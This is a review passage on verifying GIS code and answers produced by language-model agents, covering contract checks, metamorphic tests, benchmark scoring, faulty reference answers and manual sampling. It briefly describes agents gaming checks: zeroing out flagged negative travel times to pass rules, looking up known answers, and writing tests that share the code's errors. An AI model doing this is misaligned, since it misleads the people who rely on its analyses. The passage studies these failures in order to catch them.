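Xiao and colleagues count a program as correct if it runs and breaks none of GeoContra's rules. The same rules produce the feedback for repairs, so a model can improve its score by removing whatever the checks flag, even if its answer is still wrong. For example, DeepSeek alone wrote a program that reported negative travel times to hospitals in Watertown. A model could satisfy the rule against negative times by replacing them with zeros, without finding out why they were negative.

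The comparison is also uneven, because the assisted model receives the constraints and the required and forbidden methods before it writes any code. The unassisted model receives only the request, the files, their columns and the expected output. If a contract requires a row for every school, including those with a count of zero, the unassisted model may fail because it was not given that requirement. In the Watertown case, the assisted model's first program passed without repair.

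Xiao and colleagues do not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the repairs, but the repairs' effect can be roughly estimated from their averages. With GeoContra, DeepSeek averaged 0.528 repair rounds per task, and 22.5% of tasks still failed at the end. One of the published cases took two rounds, so the limit was at least two. If every task that still failed used two rounds, those tasks contributed 0.225 × 2 = 0.45 to the average. The tasks that passed contributed the remaining 0.078. Each task fixed by repair needed at least one round, so repairs fixed at most 7.8% of all tasks.

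On this estimate, at least 69.7% of DeepSeek's first programs passed when the contract was in the prompt, compared with 47.6% without it. Including the contract in the prompt would therefore account for at least 22 of the 30 points gained. The same calculation for Kimi gives at least 12 of 24 points. Repairs could have contributed more if many runs stopped before using all their rounds. But if the estimate is roughly right, an organisation could get much of the benefit by adding its rules to the agent's instructions.

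No output was compared with a reference answer, so it is unknown how many of the 77.5% were right. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a program can use the required operation, produce an implausible spatial pattern and still pass. They add that GeoContra can't repair gaps in OpenStreetMap or resolve a vague request. Pothuri and colleagues similarly object that benchmarks without reference outputs can count a result as correct when the workflow only resembles the expected one.

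### False alarms

Rules can also reject correct work, and Xiao and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. The static check looks for known ways of handling a CRS, so it might flag a correct program that handles it in an unusual way. The task check requires particular operations, so it might reject a program that gets the right result without them. In GISAgentBench, models often succeeded without an operation that the reference solution used. If false alarms are common, part of DeepSeek's measured gain came from rewriting correct programs to pass the checks.

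False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong analyses and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 analyses are wrong, it raises 45 justified alarms and 5 false ones. If only 10 are wrong, it raises 9 justified alarms and 9 false ones, and people may start to ignore the alarms because half are false.

Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, measured false alarms when checking written reasoning about places rather than GIS code. A language model first translates the question and each reasoning step into statements of a fixed form, such as the distance between two named places. An ordinary program then recomputes them from the coordinates and other data. Wang tested this on 585 GPT-4o answers, 158 of which were wrong according to published answer keys.

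With GPT-6 Sol as the translator, 9 of DATUM's 133 rejections (6.8%) and 4 of its 374 acceptances (1.1%) were mistakes. When Wang asked GPT-6 Sol directly whether each answer was right, 42.0% of the rejections and 13.5% of the acceptances were mistakes. DATUM's reliability depends on its translator, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in that role, 19.5% of the rejections were mistakes.

DATUM left the other 78 answers, or 13%, undecided, sometimes because the question was ambiguous. One question asks in which direction the Little Mermaid statue lies from Copenhagen's central station, with only the four main compass points as options. The bearing on the ground is 44.0°, slightly closer to north than to east. But the two places differ more in longitude than in latitude, so comparing raw coordinates gives east. DATUM reports that "north" is right under one reading and wrong under the other. Wang notes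 that DATUM would miss an ambiguity that isn't covered by its list of readings.

GPT-4o also used DATUM's reports to fix 103 of the 124 wrong answers that DATUM had rejected. This is better evidence of successful repair than GeoContra's gains, because the answer keys are independent of the checks. But DATUM can recompute most of these answers itself because the questions are small. Doing the same for a long GIS analysis would mean writing a second version of the whole workflow.

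### Changing the input and predicting the effect

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way whose effect on a correct answer is known, then runs the analysis again. The tester doesn't need to know either answer, only how the two should relate. These tests rerun the saved code and not the agent, which might choose different steps the second time. Four such tests fit the hospital example:

| Change to the input | Effect on a correct total | An error it reveals |
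|---|---|---|
| Move the whole county to the equator, keeping all distances on the ground | None | Buffer in degrees: 25,133 becomes 50,265 |
| Cut every tract into nine equal squares, each with a ninth of the residents | None | Whole tracts counted: 144,000 becomes 80,000 |
| Split the tracts into two halves, run each half with all 8 hospitals, and add the totals | None | Data service that returns at most 100 of the 200 tracts: the total rises |
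| Double the residents in POP20 and leave POP10 alone | Doubles | Sum of POP10: stays at 42,726 |

The details of each change matter. Moving the county east instead of to the equator would leave the faulty total at 25,133, so the test would not reveal the error. In the third test, both halves need all 8 hospitals because a circle near the dividing line reaches into both, so splitting the hospitals too could raise a false alarm. The fourth test works only if the tester knows that POP20 is the right column. An agent that loaded clinics instead of hospitals would pass all four tests.

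Researchers have used this method to find errors in the software that GIS analyses run on. In *Finding Logic Bugs in Spatial Database Engines via Affine Equivalent Inputs*, Deng, Mang and colleagues (2024) fill a database with generated shapes and count the pairs that have a given relation, such as one covering the other. They then move, rotate or stretch all the shapes in the same way and count again. These changes don't affect which shapes cover or intersect each other, so a different count indicates a bug.

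PostGIS, a widely used spatial database, once reported that a line from (0, 1) to (2, 0) did not cover the point (0.2, 0.9), which lies exactly on it. The error came from a loss of precision in an internal calculation, and PostGIS gave the right answer after the shapes were transformed.

Over four months, Deng and colleagues found 34 previously unknown bugs in four databases and a library that two of them share. Developers confirmed 30, of which 20 produced wrong results and 10 caused crashes. Other methods would have missed 14 of the 20. One such method compares the results of two databases, but databases that use the same library can return the same wrong answer.

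GeoPandas relies on this library too, so an agent can write correct code and still get a wrong result. This is probably rare, because 13 of the 20 bugs involved collections that mix shape types, which ordinary layers seldom contain.

The method needs adjusting for some analyses. Stretching a layer preserves which shapes intersect but changes distances and areas, so a test of the hospital analysis can only move or rotate the data. Rounding can also cause small differences that look like errors. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by using whole-number coordinates.

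Earlier work on metamorphic testing of mapping software found several real bugs in Google Maps. *Combining Metamorphic Testing and Machine Learning to Enhance OpenStreetMap* (2024) notes that some researchers treat a broken metamorphic relation as almost always a sign of an error.

For code written by language models, a common version of the test rewords the request. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes one SQL query for the original question and another for a reworded version, and the system compares the results. As with repeated runs of one request, different results reveal an error, but matching results are only weak evidence that the answer is right.

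No published study appears to have applied metamorphic tests to GIS code written by language models. The experiment would be fairly easy, since most of the tests need only the saved code and a modified copy of the data.

### Who writes the rules

GeoContra's benchmark avoids one of the main difficulties of using contracts, which is writing rules that match the question. Xiao and colleagues generated each request and its contract from the same template, so the two always matched. In practice, someone has to write a contract for each new question a planner types. If a model writes it and takes "hospital" to include clinics, the code can follow the rules and still answer the wrong question. MapSmith, a mapping server for agents, also checks plans before running them, but Wang points out that a well-formed plan for the wrong question still runs.

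Metamorphic tests have the same weakness. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), people usually guess the relations these tests check, collect them from volunteers or extract them from existing material, so the relations may be invalid.

Language models can write useful rules for some software. Naziri and colleagues used a tool that has models write tests, based mostly on properties stated in the documentation. They tested ten programs, including databases and compilers but no GIS software, and reported 136 previously unreported bugs. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 and rejected 3. The tool's developers had earlier reviewed 50 alarms from those a model had ranked most likely to be real, and judged only 28 to be real bugs. An office using such a tool would therefore need someone to separate real bugs from false alarms.

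An agent that tests its own code may repeat its mistake in the test. For example, an agent that believes 0.009 degrees is 1 km in every direction might check that each 1 km buffer is 0.018 degrees wide, and the faulty buffer would pass. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined this problem in finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate how structures bend and vibrate. In 249 runs, an agent submitted wrong code after checking it. The tests covered too little in 73.1% of these runs, the agent relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3%, and the tests contained the same error as the code in 28.5%.

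Having one agent write the code and another write the tests seems to help. In a further experiment by Hamdi and colleagues, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% with this setup, compared with at most 78.8% for the ordinary agents. They call the setup exploratory, and the tasks came with far more detailed specifications than most requests for a map. Still, the result suggests that whoever writes the rules for a GIS analysis should work from the user's question and the data documentation, without seeing the agent's code.

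### No evidence yet from everyday use

The September 2026 review *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* looked for evidence that such safeguards work in practice. It draws on 52 sources and lists ten controls for GIS systems that use language models. One rejects outdated maps when they enter the system. Another makes the model call a mapping tool instead of giving a distance or route from memory, and a third makes the system state the scale, units and travel mode it assumed.

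The review found no field tests of the technical controls specific to language models. It also found hardly any methods that compare a model's spatial claim with the layer it describes, and identifies this as the most significant gap. The review does not claim to cover every study, and its literature ends in January 2026, before GeoContra and DATUM appeared. But both were also tested on benchmark questions, not in an organisation's daily work.

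Eight of the ten controls are labelled as candidates that nobody has tested in the field. The other two come from established GIS practice. One is to repeat an analysis with different area units, such as census tracts and then a grid, and report whether the conclusion changes. The other is to map where the errors fall, because a good average can hide a neighbourhood where most results are wrong. Mapping errors requires correct values for comparison, which rules alone can't supply.

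## Comparing results with known answers and independent sources

Rules can reject an impossible answer, but checking whether a plausible answer is right requires comparing it with other evidence. Benchmark developers write a reference answer for each task, and how they compare an agent's work with it strongly affects the score. A planning office with a new question has no reference answer, so it must find other evidence.

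### Four ways to score an agent, and how each misjudges

The first method compares the agent's code with an expert's. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GeoAnalystBench*, used a version of CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.2 × matching word sequences + 0.2 × the same, with important words weighted more + 0.3 × matching code structure + 0.3 × matching flow of data.

None of these comparisons involves running the code. In the hospital example, an agent could copy the expert's program but set the buffer distance to 500 instead of 1,000. It would get nearly full marks despite reporting 12,566 people instead of 50,265. Another agent could use different functions and variable names, reach the right total, and score far lower.

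The second method compares the model's steps with an expert's. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was to find the most dangerous roads in Brevard County, Florida, from the locations of past crashes. GPT-4o mini listed much the same steps as the expert: attach each crash to a road, calculate a crash rate for each stretch of road, and look for clusters of high rates. But the model's code looked for clusters among the crash points themselves, so its map showed crash-prone areas instead of dangerous roads.

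Checking the tool calls an agent made would reveal that kind of mismatch, but the right calls can still produce a wrong number. Pothuri and colleagues report that agents in GISAgentBench covered 68 to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12 to 33% of the tasks.

A third method uses a language model as the judge. GeoBenchX's judges read tool calls, whereas Yu and colleagues' judge compares the finished map with a reference map. That comparison can miss wrong values that don't change how the map looks. Suppose the population of every tract in the hospital county has grown at the same rate since 2010, and the agent maps the 2010 population by mistake. If the map colours tracts by fifths, from least to most populated, it looks identical to the correct one, although every value is 15% too low.

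The fourth method compares the output file with a reference file and allows a small tolerance. This comes closest to what a user needs, but it can reject good work. For example, GISAgentBench's tolerance is too narrow to accept a hospital total calculated with circles drawn as 64-sided polygons. Experts reviewing the benchmark's draft tasks also found a scoring rule that relied on a column the request had not specified.

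A faulty method can also produce output that matches the known answer. For example, an agent that never dissolves its buffers will pass every test in which no buffers overlap.

### Two scores above 95%

GeoAnalystBench has 50 tasks from GIS tutorials and academic papers. Its highest scores are for "validity", where three commercial models reached 93.5 to 96%. A response is valid if the researchers can extract a list of steps from it, and they also checked by hand that the list was coherent and complete. The score therefore measures whether a model can write a usable plan, not whether its code runs or its result is right.

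Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 95.3%, slightly above GPT-4o mini's 95.0%, although its steps resembled the experts' much less. The best code score was 0.39, for GPT-4o mini, but this figure is uncertain because the four published components and the stated weights give 0.29. All six models are now old. Zhang and colleagues call for rigorous tests before anyone claims that language models can fully automate GIS work.

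The 97% that Luo and colleagues report for their code-writing agent refers to its results. They took their 70 tasks and data from a GIS textbook and an earlier paper. Forty of the tasks are basic, with one or two subtasks each, such as drawing a 100 m buffer around a polygon. Of the ten most advanced tasks, the code-writing agent solved nine and the function-calling agent solved six. The researchers had designed the function-calling agent's 40 functions to be sufficient for the benchmark.

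They checked the outputs by hand, for example by opening buffers in QGIS and measuring them. For complex tasks, they accepted any result that served the purpose of the analysis. This avoids rejecting a valid alternative, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement than a fixed tolerance does.

Each system could attempt a task up to five times, and one success was enough. If an agent has a 33% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

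1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 86%.

Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. Luo and colleagues report that the code-writing agent took an average of 1.35 rounds per solved task. If a round is one attempt, as their discussion suggests, the 68 solved tasks took about 92 attempts, including about 24 retries. Between 6 and 24 tasks then needed a retry, so the success rate on the first attempt was between 63 and 89%.

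A user without the reference answer has a further problem, because nothing tells them which of the five attempts to keep.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Test | Tasks and source | Length | Help given | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoAnalystBench | 50, from tutorials and papers | 3 to 10 steps | Suggested methods, sometimes background knowledge and data descriptions | A usable list of steps | 96% |
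| GeoAgentBench | 53, from an earlier benchmark and a textbook | 7 calls on average | 117 tools and their error messages | Each step has the right tool and arguments | 43.0% of steps, with the simplest agent design |
| GeoBenchX | 202, mostly generated from practitioners' examples | 5 calls on average | 23 tools and a list of 50 datasets | Language models judge that the calls match a reference | 53% of solvable tasks |
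| GISAgentBench | 349, from a practitioners' forum | 12 calls on average | 128 tools, the data and the required output format | The file matches within 0.01%, in one attempt | 32.7% |
| GeoJSON Agents | 70, from a textbook and an earlier paper | Mostly one or two subtasks | A Python environment and up to five attempts | Researchers accept the output of at least one attempt | 97.1% |

The two ends of this range, 33% and 97%, come from tests that differ in almost every column. GISAgentBench sets long tasks, allows one attempt and compares files strictly, while most of the GeoJSON tasks are short and allow retries, so the gap is weak evidence of which agent is better. GISclaw's 96% and GeoNatureAgent's top score of 60.8% are also hard to compare with other results, because every GISclaw prompt included an expert's workflow and GeoNatureAgent's score would be much higher with partial credit.

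None of these studies scored the same runs by all four methods, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from scoring rather than the tasks. An organisation choosing an agent would learn most from a test that resembles its own work, allows one attempt and checks the actual output.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a strict comparison is unreliable if the reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

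A language model first tested each reference query against the database and reported possible faults. Two researchers then independently checked every flagged example, and the whole team settled disagreements. They also searched other examples for the same kinds of mistake. The count would not include an error that neither the model nor these searches found.

Some of the errors are unclear questions whose reference answer is defensible. Excluding every example labelled ambiguous, including those with other errors, still leaves errors in 185 of 498 examples (37%) and 58 of 121 (48%). The reference answers are therefore unreliable even by this lenient count.

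One faulty example asks for daily weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database expects longitude first, but the annotator entered latitude first, so the reference query searches in north-western Ukraine. An agent that enters the coordinates correctly is therefore marked wrong.

Jin and Zhu then took a random sample of 100 questions from the larger set behind BIRD Mini-Dev and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 published systems on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62 to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems fell by as many as nine places. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 means identical order), and with 16 systems a correlation that small could be due to chance. Some corrections also made the question clearer, so the new scores partly reflect an easier task.

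For six questions, a wrong query had returned the right answer by luck, so the team added rows to the database. Designers of geographic tests can do the same by placing two hospitals 1 km apart, so that skipping the dissolve step changes the total. Pothuri and colleagues similarly added overlapping parcels and narrow slivers to clean layers.

The audit doesn't give an error rate for geographic benchmarks, and there appears to be no comparable audit of one. Geographic reference answers can also contain other kinds of error, such as a missed reprojection. Expert review should help, but it can miss errors. Spider 2.0's creators had corrected 45% of its examples in one round of review and 5% in the next before Jin and Zhu found the remaining errors.

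Errors in the reference files could lower the measured scores on GISAgentBench, where the best model solved 114 of 349 tasks (32.7%). If a tenth of the files were wrong and the model matched none of those, it would have solved 114 of the 314 tasks with correct reference files, or 36%. If half were wrong, it would have solved 65%. An error rate that high seems unlikely because three experts traced the solutions step by step, but 32.7% may still understate what the model can do.

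### Official totals and second sources

In daily work, the quickest outside check is often an official total, which statisticians call a control total. In the hospital example, the tract populations should add up to the county's official total of 400,000. The totals can match even when the details are wrong. If the agent shifts the population column by one row, every tract gets another tract's residents, but the sum is still 400,000. Totals for individual towns would probably reveal the shift.

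An office can also test the agent on a question its staff have already answered carefully. If the agent can't reproduce last year's figure from last year's data, the staff find out before relying on it for new work. The agent shouldn't have access to the old report, because an agent that can search the web might look up the answer.

A second dataset helps to find missing features. Suppose a property register lists 900 buildings in a town and OpenStreetMap lists 800, with 720 in both. OpenStreetMap thus has 80% of the register's buildings. If it also has 80% of the buildings that the register lacks, the town has

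800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000 buildings.

The two sources together list 980 buildings, so about 20 are in neither. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. If volunteers copied many buildings from the register, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

An analyst can check a single number by calculating it a second way. For the hospital question, they could count the homes inside the circles and multiply by the average household size. With 20,100 homes and 2.5 people in each, the result is 50,250, close to the expected 50,265. This check doesn't use the census column or divide tracts by area, so it would expose a mistake in either. But if the analyst reuses the agent's circles, the check will repeat any error in their size or position.

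### Why two runs can agree and both be wrong

Two runs that use the same dataset share its gaps. If the hospital layer lacks one of the eight hospitals, two different models can both analyze it correctly and still both report 43,982 people. Two runs of the same model can also repeat the same mistake, such as summing the outdated POP10 column. Rerunning the model on a different dataset doesn't help if it measures distance in degrees each time.

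How much agreement is worth depends on how often the causes of error are shared. Suppose each of two runs has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Even if two wrong runs always gave the same number, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong would be

0.04 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 6%.

Now suppose half of each run's errors come from a shared cause that makes both report the same wrong number. This happens 10% of the time. In the other 90%, each run goes wrong independently with a chance of one in nine, so both are right 71% of the time. If independent errors give different numbers, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

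0.10 ÷ (0.71 + 0.10) ≈ 12%.

In that case, agreement removes less than half of the original risk. An office can't easily measure the shared part for its own agent, so it should treat the 6% as a best case.

People and models can also make the same errors. In Jin and Zhu's audit, some annotators had forgotten to make their queries count each item only once. One system made the same mistake on two of the affected questions and got full marks until the researchers corrected the reference.

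The second run should therefore change the part of the analysis that is most doubtful. If the hospital list looks incomplete, using a different list is more useful than using a different model. If the request was vague, a person should interpret it again without seeing the agent's plan.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Many analyses produce thousands of rows, such as addresses matched to school districts. A person can check a random sample of them against an independent source. If a share p of all rows is wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen rows contain no error is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At an error rate of 4.9%, that chance is about 5%:

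0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If all 60 rows are correct, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For any sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rows, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 rows. A single error among the 60 raises the limit to about 8%.

A dataset can contain errors even when a sample of it has none. If 1% of the rows are wrong, a sample of 60 will miss all of them 55% of the time. The error rate is also a share of rows, not of people, so a single wrong row could be the district with the most residents.

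The calculation's 5% limit applies only to errors that occur separately in individual rows, such as a misread address. It doesn't apply to a wrong population column, which affects every row. Comparing a single row with the right source will reveal that error, but a checker who uses the same wrong column will miss it whether they check 60 rows or 6,000.

Where the sample comes from also matters. The join that lost the leading zeros of US county codes, for example, dropped a tenth of the counties. A random sample of 60 from the original county list would almost certainly include at least one of the missing counties, but a sample from the finished table would include none.

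### The Pesaro study

Pierdicca, Muralikrishna and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of LLMs for GIS-Based Spatial Analysis*, compared an automated system with ten experienced analysts on six tasks, using data on more than 21,000 buildings in Pesaro, Italy. The analysts worked in QGIS, while the system received the tasks in plain language and used GPT-4 to write Python code. The analysts took 1 hour 45 minutes on average, and the system took 27 minutes.

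| Task | Analysts, average minutes | System, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair faulty shapes and values | 60 | 1.2 |
| Merge a table with the building layer | 30 | 0.8 |
| Map building heights | 5 | 7 |
| Map construction years | 2 | 8 |
| Assign buildings to neighbourhoods | 3 | 6 |
| Find buildings within 1 km of the centre | 5 | 4 |

The entire time saving came from the first two tasks. On the other four, the analysts took 15 minutes in total and the system took 25. The system was slower on three of the six tasks, although Pierdicca and colleagues write that automation consistently reduced the time for individual tasks. They report no separate time for checking the system's work, and an office would have to add that time.

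Pierdicca and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing the outputs and describing the match in words, such as "consistent results". The analysts were confident in the system's outputs after reviewing them. The paper gives no error rate for these six tasks and no count of buildings that differed. Pierdicca and colleagues leave such measures to future work.

A count would have been most useful for the repair task, where the system saved the most time. A program that removes odd values in a minute can also remove correct ones. The agent in the earlier log, for example, deleted a hospital because it had no telephone number. Comparing 60 random buildings with the analysts' repaired layer would have put a limit on the share of buildings that differed.

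In a separate test that did use reference answers, the system ran the open model DeepSeek-R1-70B instead and got 27 of 30 questions about Pesaro right (90%). The stated rules required numbers to match exactly, but five of the accepted answers were slightly off. One gave the city's population as 94,520 instead of 94,500. Under the exact rule, the score would have been 22 out of 30 (73%). All five differences are below 0.3%, so they would rarely matter in practice, but they show how much a score can depend on the tolerance.

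One of the three rejected answers is a silent error from real data. The system answered that 46% of residents live within 2 km of a hospital, but the reference answer was 82%. It had measured the buffer in degrees, even though the developers had built in a step that should convert layers to metres before measuring any distance. An official who didn't know the city well could easily have believed the 46% figure.

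Another rejected answer raises doubts about the reference itself. The question was what share of the area lies more than 500 m from both schools and hospitals. The reference was 7%, and the system answered about 25%. Pesaro has 54 schools and covers 126.8 km², according to the same list of answers. Circles of 500 m around all the schools cover at most

54 × π × 0.5² ≈ 42.4 km²,

which is a third of the city. Reaching 93% would take nearly 100 hospitals. Unless the question referred to only part of the city, such as its built-up area, the reference answer is wrong, and so is the system's.
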